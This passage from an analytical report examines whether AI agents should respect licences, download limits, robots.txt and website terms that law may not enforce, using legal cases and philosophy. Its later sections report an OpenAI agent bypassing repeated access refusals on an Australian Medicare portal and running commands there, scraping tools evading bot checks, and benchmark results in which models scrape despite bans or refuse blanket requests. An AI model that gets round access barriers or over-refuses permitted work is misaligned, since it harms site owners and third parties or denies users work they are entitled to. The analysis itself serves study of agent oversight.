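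American courts have sometimes treated heavy traffic as a trespass on the computers that receive it. In 2000 a court stopped an auction comparison site from crawling eBay, where its crawler accounted for about 1.5 percent of daily traffic. California's Supreme Court later rejected a similar claim against a man who had emailed tens of thousands of Intel employees, because he had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked.

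Speed alone is a poor test of whether an agent has exceeded its user's permission. A student can find in a minute, by searching a database, what once took a week to find in printed volumes, and nobody thinks she has exceeded her permission. Scale matters when the owner's price, equipment or safeguards depended on visitors being slow. Elsevier has a separate clause on mining, which suggests that it regards bulk analysis as different from very fast reading.

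Sometimes the number of agents causes the problem, rather than the speed of any one. In March 2026 an AI agent called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing Wikipedia articles, and Wikipedia banned it after volunteers noticed. Members of the public may edit Wikipedia, so a person could have done much of the same work with permission. But Pattison and colleagues acknowledge that hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check new edits, and they think the ban is compatible with proportional restriction. The user's own permission to edit doesn't answer this objection, which concerns the effect of many people delegating at once.

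### What the student may delegate

In the database example, the agent's ignorance of the publisher's licence gives it no extra freedom. The student's access comes from the university, which could pass on only what it had bought. The licence therefore limits what she may delegate, even if it binds neither her nor the AI company as a contract.

The Irish agreement bans automated downloading programs, and an AI agent probably counts as one. If it does, the student had no permission to send it for even the first article, let alone article 201. Read literally, the view therefore gives the agent no permission to download any of them.

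Pattison and colleagues would question the ban. Preventing people from copying the whole database is a legitimate aim, but a download limit might achieve it while letting an agent fetch forty articles at a reader's pace. The publisher could reply that it has chosen to license reading and mining on different terms, and Pattison and colleagues recognise an interest in selective contracting. Until the law adopts their test, the university has still agreed to the stricter rule.

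The view is easier to apply to the refusal after 200 articles. If the database would have blocked the student too, her agent may not continue either, and it may not switch to another login or disguise itself to get more. If the database blocked the agent only because its requests were too fast, the student might still be allowed to download the next article by hand.

The August ruling would help the AI company most if the agent worked through the student's own browser. If the agent ran on the company's servers and contacted the database directly, a court might decide that the visit was made by the company, which is not a member of the university.

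The student believes she may download everything, but she does not know the limits of the permission she has passed to the agent. The agent should therefore ask her to check with the library before a large download. If she wants only a few articles, it could reasonably assume that she may read what her login opens. Under a licence like the Irish one, though, it would be wrong to assume that she may have a machine collect them.

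## The view that agents should respect restrictions the law does not enforce

A walker who finds a farm gate shut usually shuts it again behind her, even though she has promised the farmer nothing and he is unlikely to sue. She follows a rule she has never read because she can guess that there are sheep in the field and can see who would suffer if they got onto the road.

Some people think AI agents should treat many unseen restrictions like the gate. They can agree that the publisher's licence puts no contractual duty on the student or her agent, since people can wrong each other without breaking a contract. Their view also depends little on whether software can have moral duties of its own. If the student has a good reason to hold back, her agent should act on it when she is not watching, and its developer can design it to do so.

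### Making someone else break a promise

If a tenant has promised her landlord that nobody will smoke in her flat, a guest who smokes there is not liable for breach of contract. But if he knew about the promise, most people would think he had behaved badly, mainly towards the tenant, because he made her break her word.

*Complicity* is responsibility for one's part in someone else's wrong. The usual example is the driver who waits outside while his friend robs a bank. The tenant is unlike the robber because she wanted to do the right thing, and this affects who can release the guest from the restriction. If she tells him that she has settled the matter with the landlord, he has little reason to go outside.

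The student may be in the guest's position. If her agent carries on after the refusal, it could put the university in breach of its promise to the publisher. She would hardly ever be liable for the tort of inducing breach, but the moral argument has a lower threshold and applies if she knew what her downloading would do to the university, or could easily have found out.

However, the university may not have broken any promise. If, like MIT, it promised only to take care, one student's downloads do not break that promise, so she is not complicit in any wrong. The argument is stronger once the publisher has complained and the library has asked its users to stop, because the university then depends on their cooperation to keep its promise.

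Oddly, the argument also implies that if a university gave in to publishers' demands for wider liability, its students would have a stronger moral reason to obey a contract that nobody had shown them, because the university would be in breach more often. Two parties could then add to an outsider's burdens, which is what privity exists to prevent. A defender can reply that people often affect each other's reasons. For example, a man who bets his savings on a friend passing an exam gives the friend a reason to revise, though perhaps not a very strong one.

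### The village well

During a drought, a village agrees that each household will draw two buckets a day from the well. A family that moved in last week draws twenty. The family never agreed to the limit, but the well still has water only because everyone else has kept to it.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the principle behind the villagers' complaint in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). He argued that people who restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls later called this the duty of *fair play*, and held that it binds a person only if the scheme is just and the person has accepted its benefits.

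Some online resources are like the well. A publisher can open a database to a whole campus partly because most readers take only a few articles at a time. Swartz took many more, and everyone at MIT lost access for a while. By this argument, the student owes restraint more to the other readers, who would lose their access, than to the publisher.

Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, playing music and telling stories. One man has enjoyed listening from his window. Nozick denied that the man must give up a day when his turn comes, because the neighbours never asked whether he wanted the entertainment in exchange for a day of his time. He argued that if they could bind him this way, anyone could throw books into people's houses and demand payment.

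The objection works when people cannot avoid the benefit. The philosopher A. John Simmons answered it in 1979 by distinguishing people who merely receive a benefit from those who accept it, for instance by going out of their way to get it. A downloader clearly accepts the benefit, since her agent logs in, searches and requests one article after another, and she could stop it at any time.

Simmons also thought that people must take the benefit knowingly, which is a bigger problem for the argument. The student may believe that she is using a service her fees have paid for, like a gym. She may be right, because a publisher that sells access is running a business, and its customers do not usually owe one another restraint. For example, passengers who find a cheap fare do not wrong the passengers who paid more.

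The fair play argument therefore depends on what the restriction protects. It applies to a limit that keeps the servers running for everyone, as it does to the rule about the well, but not to a limit of the same size that exists to sell the university a second, more expensive licence. The argument also holds only if most people keep the rule. If every other household is already drawing twenty buckets, fairness does not oblige a family to draw only two.

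### Relying on strangers

An online forum for people with a rare illness might let anyone read it but ask visitors not to copy posts elsewhere. Members have written about their symptoms and marriages in ways they would not have for a public dataset. A researcher then asks an agent to collect every post. The visitors never agreed to anything, and a short post may have little copyright protection. Copying the posts could still hurt the members badly, because they wrote expecting visitors to respect the rule.

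T. M. Scanlon's account of promises explains why such expectations can matter. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that a promise binds because of the assurance it gives. Roughly, if Ann deliberately leads Ben to expect that she will do something, knows that he wants to be sure of it, and both of them understand all this, then she must do it unless Ben releases her or she has some special justification.

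That principle does not by itself bind an outsider, and neither the researcher nor the agent gave the members any assurance. Scanlon also defended weaker duties that need no promise. People must take care not to lead others into reasonable but false expectations that could cause them serious loss, and anyone who has carelessly done so must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. But these duties also arise from a person's own actions, and the forum's members formed their expectations because of what its operator told them.

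This argument applies more strongly to AI companies than to the researcher. If a company announces that its agents obey robots.txt, a small archive may rely on that assurance and decide not to pay for a technical barrier. An agent that presents itself as an ordinary browser might also lead a website's operator to expect a person reading at a person's pace.

Without such conduct, the appeal to expectations may justify too many duties. A shop may expect that nobody will compare its prices, and may have built its business on that expectation. If an expectation were enough to create a duty, shoppers would be obliged not to compare prices.

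Supporters therefore need to explain which expectations deserve protection, and the best explanations refer to what people stand to lose and how else they could protect themselves. The patient forum could require a login, but that would turn away newly diagnosed people who come to read it. The case for restraint is strong here, mainly because of the harm to the patients. The agent would have much the same reason to leave their posts alone if the forum had no rule.

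Organisations also need to be able to rely on each other. The blog post *Law-Following AI 3* suggests that rival states may find it harder to make credible commitments if they will later act through AI agents that would break the law. Similarly, a publisher that cannot count on students' agents to comply with a library licence may charge the university more for the next one, or refuse to sell it.

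### When a habit becomes a rule

People often ask a child who picks a flower in a park, "What if everyone did that?" The question is a little unfair, because not everyone will. It is closer to a forecast when asked about an AI model. Suppose one model carries out ten million tasks a day, and one task in ten thousand runs into a download limit. If the model habitually continues through another login, it will do so a thousand times a day.

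*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's 2026 description of how its model Claude should behave, lists correlation among the differences between Claude and a human professional. Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) suggest that holding AI systems to laws written for people could slow those systems down enough for people to monitor them.

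A developer who decides how a model should respond to a refusal is thus choosing something like a rule for a large population, and should ask what would happen if agents everywhere followed it. One student who ignores a limit may do no harm, but if every agent did, databases might close to agents altogether.

This argument doesn't show which rule to choose. A model that gives up too easily also does so a thousand times a day, which wastes many people's time. A habit of deferring to website owners would also give them a great deal of power. The argument doesn't easily apply to the student either. Her forty downloads don't become more harmful because strangers' agents are downloading elsewhere, so scale gives her a much weaker reason than it gives the company that trained the model.

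### Training agents to follow the law

Several groups of scholars want developers to build respect for law into AI agents. Their proposals might already settle a student's contract problem if it counted as a legal one.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that agents as capable as human experts could endanger life, liberty and the rule of law if they were willing to break laws for their users. The conduct they want to prevent includes "crimes, torts, and other violations of the law". Torts are wrongs for which one private person can sue another, so the proposal goes beyond public law. Breaking an accepted contract would presumably count too.

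The idea is much less likely to cover a contract between other parties. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group that promotes it, describes a "Fictive Approach" under which an agent's act violates a law if a human who did the same thing would have violated it. A human reader who downloaded article 201 would not have broken any contract of her own, so the agent would not have either, though it would still have to obey copyright law.

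The institute acknowledges that the approach cannot handle a law that applies only to AI agents, because no human could break such a law. The student's case raises the same problem, because the licence bans robots. A person who did what the agent did would just be reading articles, so the comparison leaves out the publisher's concern that the reader is a robot.

Kolt and colleagues take a broader view, proposing that developers choose which areas of law an AI system should comply with, even where the law does not apply to software. Their examples of private law are agency, tort and property. Contract is not on their list, but they present the list as a set of options and nothing in it rules contract out. They treat compliance with law as a minimum, to which developers can add other standards.

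Their main reason for using law at all fits public law better than private licences. They stress that legislatures and courts in a democracy use public, accountable procedures, whereas AI companies largely write their models' rules in private. But publishers and universities also negotiate licences in private. One could reply that contract law is a public institution that lets people make binding agreements, but it generally does not bind strangers to those agreements.

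The earlier proposal *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023) mentions contracts more explicitly, including the bodies of law corresponding to intelligent agents' contracts among those that apply to them. Even there, a natural reading is that this means the contracts governing the agent's own task. The blog post *Law-Following AI 1* defined law-following AI as obeying some specified set of human rules. It left open which rules to include and did not argue for including every law. A developer could include private licences in the set, but would need a separate argument for doing so.

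The proposals are more helpful on why an agent would obey. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) contrasts two attitudes. Someone with an instrumental attitude complies when breaking the rule would leave her worse off. Someone who takes what Hart called the *internal point of view* treats the rule as a standard for her own conduct, so she might follow it and respect its purpose even when nobody can punish her. An agent with only the instrumental attitude would ignore every restriction discussed in this section, since none carries a legal penalty.

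Current models seem to differ widely in whether they respect such restrictions. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models buy supplies for a company. An environmental regulation covered large purchases, and the certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Under identical conditions, compliance rates differed by up to 46 percentage points between models. Some models followed the regulation however the researchers worded it, while others broke it when the penalty was low. Stating a penalty could even reduce compliance, because it turned the obligation into a cost-benefit calculation. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that obeys enforceable rules will also respect unenforceable ones.

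### What AI companies tell their models

The companies' own rules partly address this issue. Besides Anthropic's constitution, they include the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October 2025 and a draft code from Microsoft. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes the draft as a 37-page document that will guide models from 2027. Microsoft is not yet using it in training.

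Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are all wary of instructions from third parties. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Microsoft gives web pages, files and other AI systems no authority by default. OpenAI has a similar rule, and Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions in such material as information. The companies want to stop attackers from hijacking a model with commands hidden on a page. These rules also mean a model need not obey a website's terms merely because it has read them.

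Information can still give a reason to act. A "wet paint" sign has no authority over anyone, but a sensible person who reads it does not sit on the bench. Anthropic tells Claude not to harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. An agent that read the patients' forum rules could refuse to copy the posts for that reason, without treating the rules as orders.

Kolt and colleagues note that OpenAI requires its models to comply with applicable laws. Anthropic asks Claude to follow relevant laws, standards and policies as a conscientious professional would. That could cover a library's rules on downloading, but Claude must decide whose policies are "relevant". Microsoft expressly mentions contracts. Hennis explains that it ranks its own code above the deployer's policies, and those policies above the user's preferences, but says this ranking does not change obligations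 under law and contract. This preserves people's existing contractual duties without creating any for an outsider.

The companies differ most on obstacles. Anthropic discusses them directly, giving the example of a system that denies permission. It warns Claude against reasoning its way to the conclusion that a boundary doesn't apply, and would rather Claude report that it cannot finish a task than subvert a safeguard. Microsoft wants its models to fail a task if success would meaningfully violate its code. This rule is narrower, because a publisher's download limit is not part of the code. OpenAI tells its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants and to ask when appropriate. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the world, which would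 include a campus losing its database.

Claude, at least, would therefore have instructions to stop when the student refused, even if it knew nothing about the licence. Models that followed the other two companies' rules might also stop, but only if they saw that continuing could hurt someone or go beyond what the student had asked for.

### Law by website

Taddy, a tobacco company, printed minimum prices on its packets, but a court refused to enforce them against a retailer who knew about them. If every shop had used an AI agent to set its prices, and the agents had respected any notice on a packet, Taddy would have got its minimum prices anyway.

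The main objection to the view is that companies would be making law for everyone who uses an agent, which will soon be most people. Companies write most website terms for their own benefit. If agents honoured all of them, a hotel chain could stop people from comparing room rates, and a software firm could stop customers from publishing bad reviews. No parliament would have debated these rules, and no judge would have examined them.

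Anthropic once came close to using a company's terms in this way. Kolt and colleagues point out that its original constitution for Claude included principles based on Apple's terms of service, although the revised version does not. The principles may have been sensible, but Apple's lawyers wrote the terms to govern Apple's customers, and most people who talked to Claude had no say in the terms or the constitution.

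People limit the power of petty rules by ignoring them. They eat their own sandwiches in a café or lend a friend a password, and an owner who minds enough has to complain or persuade a court. An agent that always complied would remove this check. According to *Blind Refusal* (2026), language models already refuse to help users get around rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate.

Supporters can answer that none of their arguments requires agents to obey every private wish. Taddy's minimum price did not protect a shared resource or a vulnerable person. The retailer had given Taddy no assurance, and his lower prices saved smokers money. A ban on bad reviews is no easier to defend on these grounds. The patients' forum is different because the people who would suffer are easy to identify and did nothing to deserve harm.

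The answer works for people who can see what a restriction is for, but an agent often can't. A download limit may protect an overloaded server or sales of a profitable add-on, and "access stopped" looks the same in both cases. If the agent made the same assumption about every restriction, it would obey all of them or none, depending on whether it assumed a good reason or a bad one.

When in doubt, it is sensible for the agent to pause and ask the user. Kolt and colleagues note that the law sometimes requires a human agent to seek clarification from the person she works for. Asking gives the website's owner much less power than obeying would, because the user can hear the reason and decide that it is a bad one. But an agent that stopped to ask about every set of terms linked in a website's footer would be useless. The case for asking is strongest when the agent has found a specific sign of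 trouble and a mistake would harm someone else.

### The colleague with a deadline

The refusal after 200 articles is such a sign. The agent doesn't know what the licence allows, but it can learn from a library website that heavy downloading sometimes gets a whole campus blocked. A block could leave a colleague with a deadline without access, which is a good reason to stop regardless of whom the licence binds. The agent should not resume more slowly to stay under the limit, or try another route to the same articles, because either could make a block more likely.

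The agent has much less reason to hold back at the start. If the student wants forty articles and her agent fetches them at about the pace of a person, this is unlikely to harm anyone. The Irish licence's ban on robots would still matter if the agent knew of it, since the university has promised to respect it. The student could ask the library before going on. But the agent doesn't need to assume such a ban exists every time it opens an article.

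Once the agent has stopped, it should tell the student why and offer to draft an email to a librarian. If the library has the publisher's permission and tells her to carry on, most of the reasons for restraint no longer apply, because they concerned the university and its other readers. She can wait for the reply, since she already has 200 articles to read.

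## What a technical barrier reveals about an agreement behind it

When the database refuses the student's 201st request, her agent can't tell why from the refusal alone. The publisher's licence may set a limit, the vendor may have wrongly taken the burst of downloads as a sign of a stolen password, its servers may be overloaded, or the site may have broken. The agent needs some idea of the cause, because waiting ten minutes could be the right response to an overloaded server but would not change a licence.

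| Explanation | Clues in its favour |
|---|---|
| A licence or other contract | The message mentions permitted use, or the refusal comes at a round number of items and affects one collection but not the next |
| Security | The site shows a test for human visitors, or asks the user to confirm who she is after unusual activity |
| Privacy | The material concerns identifiable people, and access depends on who is asking |
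| Server load | Pages slowed down before the refusal, or the message gives a time to wait |
| Payment | The page shows a price, or a summary with the full text missing |
| A fault | Unrelated pages fail too, or the error changes from one attempt to the next |

Some refusals come with a status code that narrows down the reason. Under web standards, a server sends 401 when the visitor must log in, 429 when it has received too many requests, 451 when it is withholding a page for legal reasons, and a code in the 500s when the server itself has failed. A plain 403 means only that the server understood the request and will not fulfil it.

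Several explanations can be true at once. JSTOR had both a licence and crashed servers to think about when it blocked MIT.

An agent can check most of these clues without testing the barrier. It can read the message, look at the library's help page, or ask the student whether the article opens in her own browser. It would also learn something by trying one route after another until one worked, but the barrier may exist to prevent that.

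### How much robots.txt reveals about the terms

A clue is useful only if it appears more often when a restriction exists than when it does not. The ratio of those two frequencies is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a smoke alarm sounds in 90% of kitchens with a fire and 3% without one. The ratio is 30, so the alarm is strong evidence of fire. An alarm that sounded equally often in both would have a ratio of 1 and would not be evidence of fire.

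Imperial and colleagues classified 1,895 popular websites, and their results can be used to calculate this ratio for robots.txt. The file is an obvious place for an agent to look for a ban, though it is not itself a barrier.

| | robots.txt restricts scraping | robots.txt does not | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms forbid scraping | 501 | 1,024 | 1,525 |
| Terms do not forbid it | 101 | 269 | 370 |
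| Total | 602 | 1,293 | 1,895 |
| Share whose terms forbid it | 83% | 79% | 80% |

Robots.txt restricts scraping on 33% of the 1,525 sites whose terms forbid it and on 27% of the 370 sites whose terms do not, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

Before an agent looks at robots.txt, the odds that one of these sites bans scraping in its terms are about 4 to 1. A restriction in robots.txt raises the odds to about 5 to 1, and an open file lowers them to about 3.8 to 1. An open robots.txt is therefore almost no evidence that the terms permit scraping. Agents often treat it as permission anyway. They gave it as their reason in nearly 70% of the violations they explained.

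Atkinson sensibly advises checking the terms when robots.txt blocks bots, but on these figures deployers have almost as much reason to check when it doesn't. The terms and robots.txt probably differ because people write them for different purposes. A lawyer can ban all automated collection in a shop's terms with little harm to the business, but an engineer who blocks every crawler in robots.txt could make the shop hard to find in search engines.

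The sample covers only heavily visited English-language sites that people could reach from the United States in February 2026. A small site, such as a village choir's, may have no terms at all. Of the 370 sites without a ban, 139 had no terms. Among sites that did have terms, 87% banned scraping. The gap between 83% and 79% is barely larger than chance might produce in a sample of this size. A ban may not be binding, and it may not cover an agent that opens one page for one reader.

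Real barriers are not a reliable guide to the terms either. About 30% of the sites used a protection service that blocked the researchers' program from every page, including the terms, so the researchers had to open those sites by hand. An agent blocked this way cannot read the terms that might explain the block. About 80% of the sites banned scraping in their terms, so at least roughly half of the sample must have banned it without using this kind of block.

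### When to proceed, stop or ask

The odds alone do not settle what an agent should do, because some mistakes cost much more than others. The following rule is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Let

- *p* be the chance that a restriction exists and deserves respect,
- *H* be the harm of crossing it,
- *B* be the benefit that the user loses if the agent stops needlessly, and
- *c* be the cost of asking.

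Proceeding does harm only if there is such a restriction, so its expected loss is *pH*. Stopping wastes something only if there is no restriction, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*B*. Asking loses *c* whether or not there is a restriction. The agent should choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

A refusal mainly affects one part of *p*, the chance that a restriction exists, and may give no hint whether the restriction deserves respect.

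Three cases show how the rule works, with every cost in minutes of somebody's time.

A traveller's agent wants to open one page of a public train timetable and has not read the site's terms. There may be a 79% chance that the terms ban scraping, but perhaps only one such ban in twenty deserves respect when the visitor wants a single page for a single reader. So *p*, the chance that the terms contain a ban that deserves respect in this case, is about 0.04.

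The researcher's agent is collecting posts from the rare-illness forum when it reaches a notice that the remaining posts are for members only. The notice is very likely deliberate, with a good reason behind it. The researcher could use a published survey instead, which would take an hour's work. The volunteers who run the forum would need half an hour to deal with a request.

The student's agent got through 200 articles before the refusal. If it continues, the publisher might block the whole campus, but if it stops needlessly, she will lose two hours finding the other articles by hand. Emailing a librarian would take ten minutes.

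| Case | *p* | *H* | *B* | *c* | Proceed | Stop | Ask | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | 0.04 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 0.4 | 19.2 | 5 | Proceed |
| Patients' forum | 0.9 | 1,000 | 60 | 30 | 900 | 6 | 30 | Stop |
| Article 201 | 0.6 | 600 | 120 | 10 | 360 | 48 | 10 | Ask |

Time is a poor measure of what the patients could suffer, but any plausible figure for *H* gives the same answer.

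The student's agent needs only a rough estimate of *p*, because asking is the best choice whenever *p* is between about 2% and 92%. Proceeding has a lower expected loss than asking only if 600*p* is less than 10, and stopping has a lower expected loss than asking only if 120(1 − *p*) is less than 10.

The agent should also never ask if the expected loss from asking is more than *BH*/(*B* + *H*). Proceeding and stopping have that same expected loss when *p* = *B*/(*B* + *H*), and at any other value of *p*, one of them has a smaller one. For the student, the limit is 100 minutes.

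The rule is easy to misuse. The agent's developer or deployer would choose the numbers, though much of the harm falls on strangers, and an agent with a low *H* built in would almost always proceed. The rule also assumes that the person who answers knows the answer. The student can say what she wants, but she would have to ask a librarian what the licence allows. The rule also lets a large enough benefit outweigh any harm. People who think the patients have a right to be left alone would reject that.

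### Signs and locks

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, whether or not the visitor has agreed to anything. A measure does this if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a visitor to supply information or go through some process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work, as a password screen does. Circumventing includes avoiding or bypassing the measure without the owner's authority.

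Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable and CNET, used robots.txt to tell OpenAI's GPTBot to stay away from its sites. It alleged that GPTBot collected their pages anyway, and that doing so was circumvention. On 15 December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the circumvention claim. Goldman's *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* quotes the judge, who compared the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", which does not control access to a lawn.

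Ziff Davis then tried to add allegations that OpenAI had encouraged website owners to rely on robots.txt, found that obeying the files hindered its own work, and reconfigured its crawler to bypass them. Three days after the dismissal, Judge Stein (2025) refused to allow the change in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. He reasoned that robots.txt affects a crawler only if the crawler's maker chooses to follow it, which would be true even if every reputable maker did.

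The rulings interpret one statute. Goldman notes that they leave open whether a site can use robots.txt to limit access under other laws, such as those on trespass and computer intrusion.

A written notice may also be better evidence of an owner's wishes than a technical barrier. A line in robots.txt that names GPTBot leaves little doubt that the owner wants GPTBot to stay out, whereas a page that fails to load may only be broken.

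Reddit's suit against SerpApi and Perplexity concerned a technical barrier called SearchGuard, which Google uses to protect its results pages by testing whether visitors are people or programs. Reddit alleged that SerpApi, which sells data from those pages, got past the tests by imitating human visitors, and that Perplexity used SerpApi's tool to collect excerpts from Reddit posts. The two companies replied that SearchGuard could not control access to text that anyone could read in a browser.

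In July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer, also in New York, rejected that argument. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that he compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition system that opens a house's front door only for residents. He let most of Reddit's section 1201 claims go ahead, though Reddit still has to prove its allegations.

Under this reasoning, a barrier can count as a lock against an agent even if the agent's user could get past it freely. Engelmayer also thought that Perplexity itself could be liable, because it had allegedly set up and run the searches. Perplexity fared better a few days later in the Ninth Circuit's Amazon ruling, which applied different statutes to an agent that worked through the customer's own browser.

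### One barrier and three unseen contracts

Section 1201 protects a measure only if it operates with the copyright owner's authority, so a court may need to know about the agreement behind it. Google sued SerpApi in California over the same system, SearchGuard. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the complaint on 20 July 2026, partly because Google had not adequately alleged that the owners of licensed material on its results pages had authorised SearchGuard. According to PPC Land's *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts* (2026), the court said it could not reasonably infer this without the text of the licences. Reddit did better in New York because it had described specific restrictions in its deal with Google.

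Google's amended complaint relied partly on three agreements that it neither filed nor quoted. In August SerpApi (2026) asked the court to dismiss that complaint too, objecting that the agreements were "undisclosed and unquoted". Google said one of them required it to make reasonable efforts to protect licensed material from unauthorised access. SerpApi answered that such a clause might be about hackers rather than bots on a public page. It also argued that the ban on bots in Google's own terms showed only what Google wanted, not what the copyright owners had authorised.

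Another agreement required Google to prevent outsiders from downloading the material. SerpApi replied, "An anti-download provision is not an anti-access provision." By November the judge had dismissed the amended complaint as well. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, notes that the court did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful and gave Google until 30 November to try again.

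Google had a sophisticated barrier and told the court that contracts lay behind it, yet the judge would not guess what they contained. An agent that meets an unexplained refusal has even less information. It may suspect that a licence exists, but it should not assume that it knows the terms. It also needs less evidence than the judge did, because it may only be deciding whether to send an email, while the judge was deciding whether Google could pursue a claim worth $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention.

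The student's download limit is more like SearchGuard than robots.txt, because the database itself withholds article 201. The publisher would probably have less trouble than Google showing authority, since publishers often own the copyright in their articles or hold exclusive rights. If her agent used another login to keep downloading, a court might decide that it had bypassed an access control.

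A court might instead treat the limit as a control on copying, because the student already has access to the database. Section 1201 forbids supplying tools to defeat copying controls but does not forbid defeating them, so only ordinary copyright law would cover the copying.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent used an Australian government website to reach files that the government considers non-public. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards on its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website that produces reports on the use and cost of health services.

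Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent got around blocks that had repeatedly rejected its requests. He called the incident unacceptable and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the government had found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information. OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force to help prevent further incidents, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

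Archived copies of the website complicate the government's account. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that the portal had required no login for more than ten years. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also let guests in automatically, and the site's code directed people who wanted statistics to the guest route. The agent may therefore have followed the site's directions. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who was interviewed for the article, said it was still unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

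Later evidence gives the government's account more support. In an email to the agency on 10 September, OpenAI wrote that its model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The agency's security staff then confirmed that the site had a vulnerability.

Open guest access would explain why the agent needed no password. It does not easily explain the test file, although the reporter had suggested that files written to the server might be ordinary chart images. Most likely, the site let guests in and the agent then did something there that the owner had not meant guests to do.

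Even if the agent did not break through a technical barrier, it could have treated the refusals as evidence of a deliberate block. One refusal might be caused by a fault. Suppose a deliberate block is three times as likely as a fault to produce each refusal. If the refusals are independent, three of them multiply the odds of a deliberate block by 27. Refusals from the same server are not fully independent, because one fault can cause them all, so the true figure would be lower. But if, as Albanese said, the agent tried different techniques, a single fault becomes a less convincing explanation.

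The guest route, by contrast, was evidence of permission, because a site normally permits visitors to go where it sends them. But that permission covers only what guests ordinarily come for, in this case reports on medical spending. Similarly, a hotel's open front door invites people into the lobby, but a visitor whom the receptionist has twice turned away from the back office can't treat an open office window as an invitation.

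The refusals did not reveal a contract, and there may not have been one. The public health agency more likely closed part of its site for security or privacy. The agent could not know beforehand that it would find no patient records, so it had to allow for much greater harm than seems to have occurred. It could have reported the refusals to OpenAI's researchers, who could have emailed the agency for the figures.

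## Whether agents follow terms they can read, and who should supply them

Giving an AI agent the terms of a website or a licence helps only if the agent then follows them. In ScrapeBench, published in November 2026, Imperial and colleagues tested whether agents follow such terms. They gave six language models a tool that fetches web pages and let each model use it up to five times per website. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max.

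The basic request was to scrape a named site's landing page, usually its home page. On the 1,626 sites that prohibit scraping, an agent violated the ban if it fetched that page or any other ordinary page, and complied if it fetched none. On the 269 sites without a ban, fetching nothing counted as over-refusal. Opening the terms or robots.txt never counted against an agent.

The researchers worded the request in eight ways. The first was the plain request, and the second added that most websites have policies on scraping. The third told the agent to comply with those policies, and the fourth linked to them. Two versions pasted in the full text, one of them with an instruction to comply. The seventh pasted in the text and warned that ignoring it could breach a contract or break the law. The eighth told the agent to ignore the terms.

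The table shows how often each model complied on the sites with a ban, for four of the eight versions. It also includes human participants, who did not receive the last version.

| Request | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Kimi | Grok | Qwen | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | 11% | near 0% | 48.9% |
| Links to the terms | 41.5% | 16.6% | 14.2% | 4.7% | 7.9% | 7.6% | 57.3% |
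| Legal warning | 85.9% | 85.7% | 60.6% | 62.7% | 59.7% | 13.8% | 65.1% |
| "Ignore the terms" | 99.7% | 41.6% | 11.7% | 9.5% | 0.6% | 1.7% | – |

Pasting in the text of the terms made the biggest difference. Even without a warning or an instruction to comply, it raised compliance to 83.6% for Claude, 75.2% for Gemini and 73.9% for GPT, though Qwen stayed at 2.9%. Reminding the models that most sites have policies did very little, and none complied more than 6% of the time.

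Claude's 99.7% in the last row is weak evidence that it was following the terms, because when told to ignore them it also refused on 98.5% of the sites that had no ban. Imperial and colleagues read its answers and found blanket refusals, which the wording of the request may have triggered. With the terms pasted in, Claude refused on 83.6% of the sites with a ban and only 8.2% of those without one, so it was responding to their content.

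### Opening the terms without following them

When the researchers supplied links, GPT opened the terms on 82.8% of the sites with a ban and robots.txt on all of them, yet complied on only 14.2%. It may often not have seen the ban, because the tool returned only the first 8,000 characters of a page, whereas the pasted terms could run to 100,000. A ban halfway through a long document would appear in the pasted version but not in the fetched one. The tool marked where it cut a page, so a careful agent could have noticed that some of the terms were missing.

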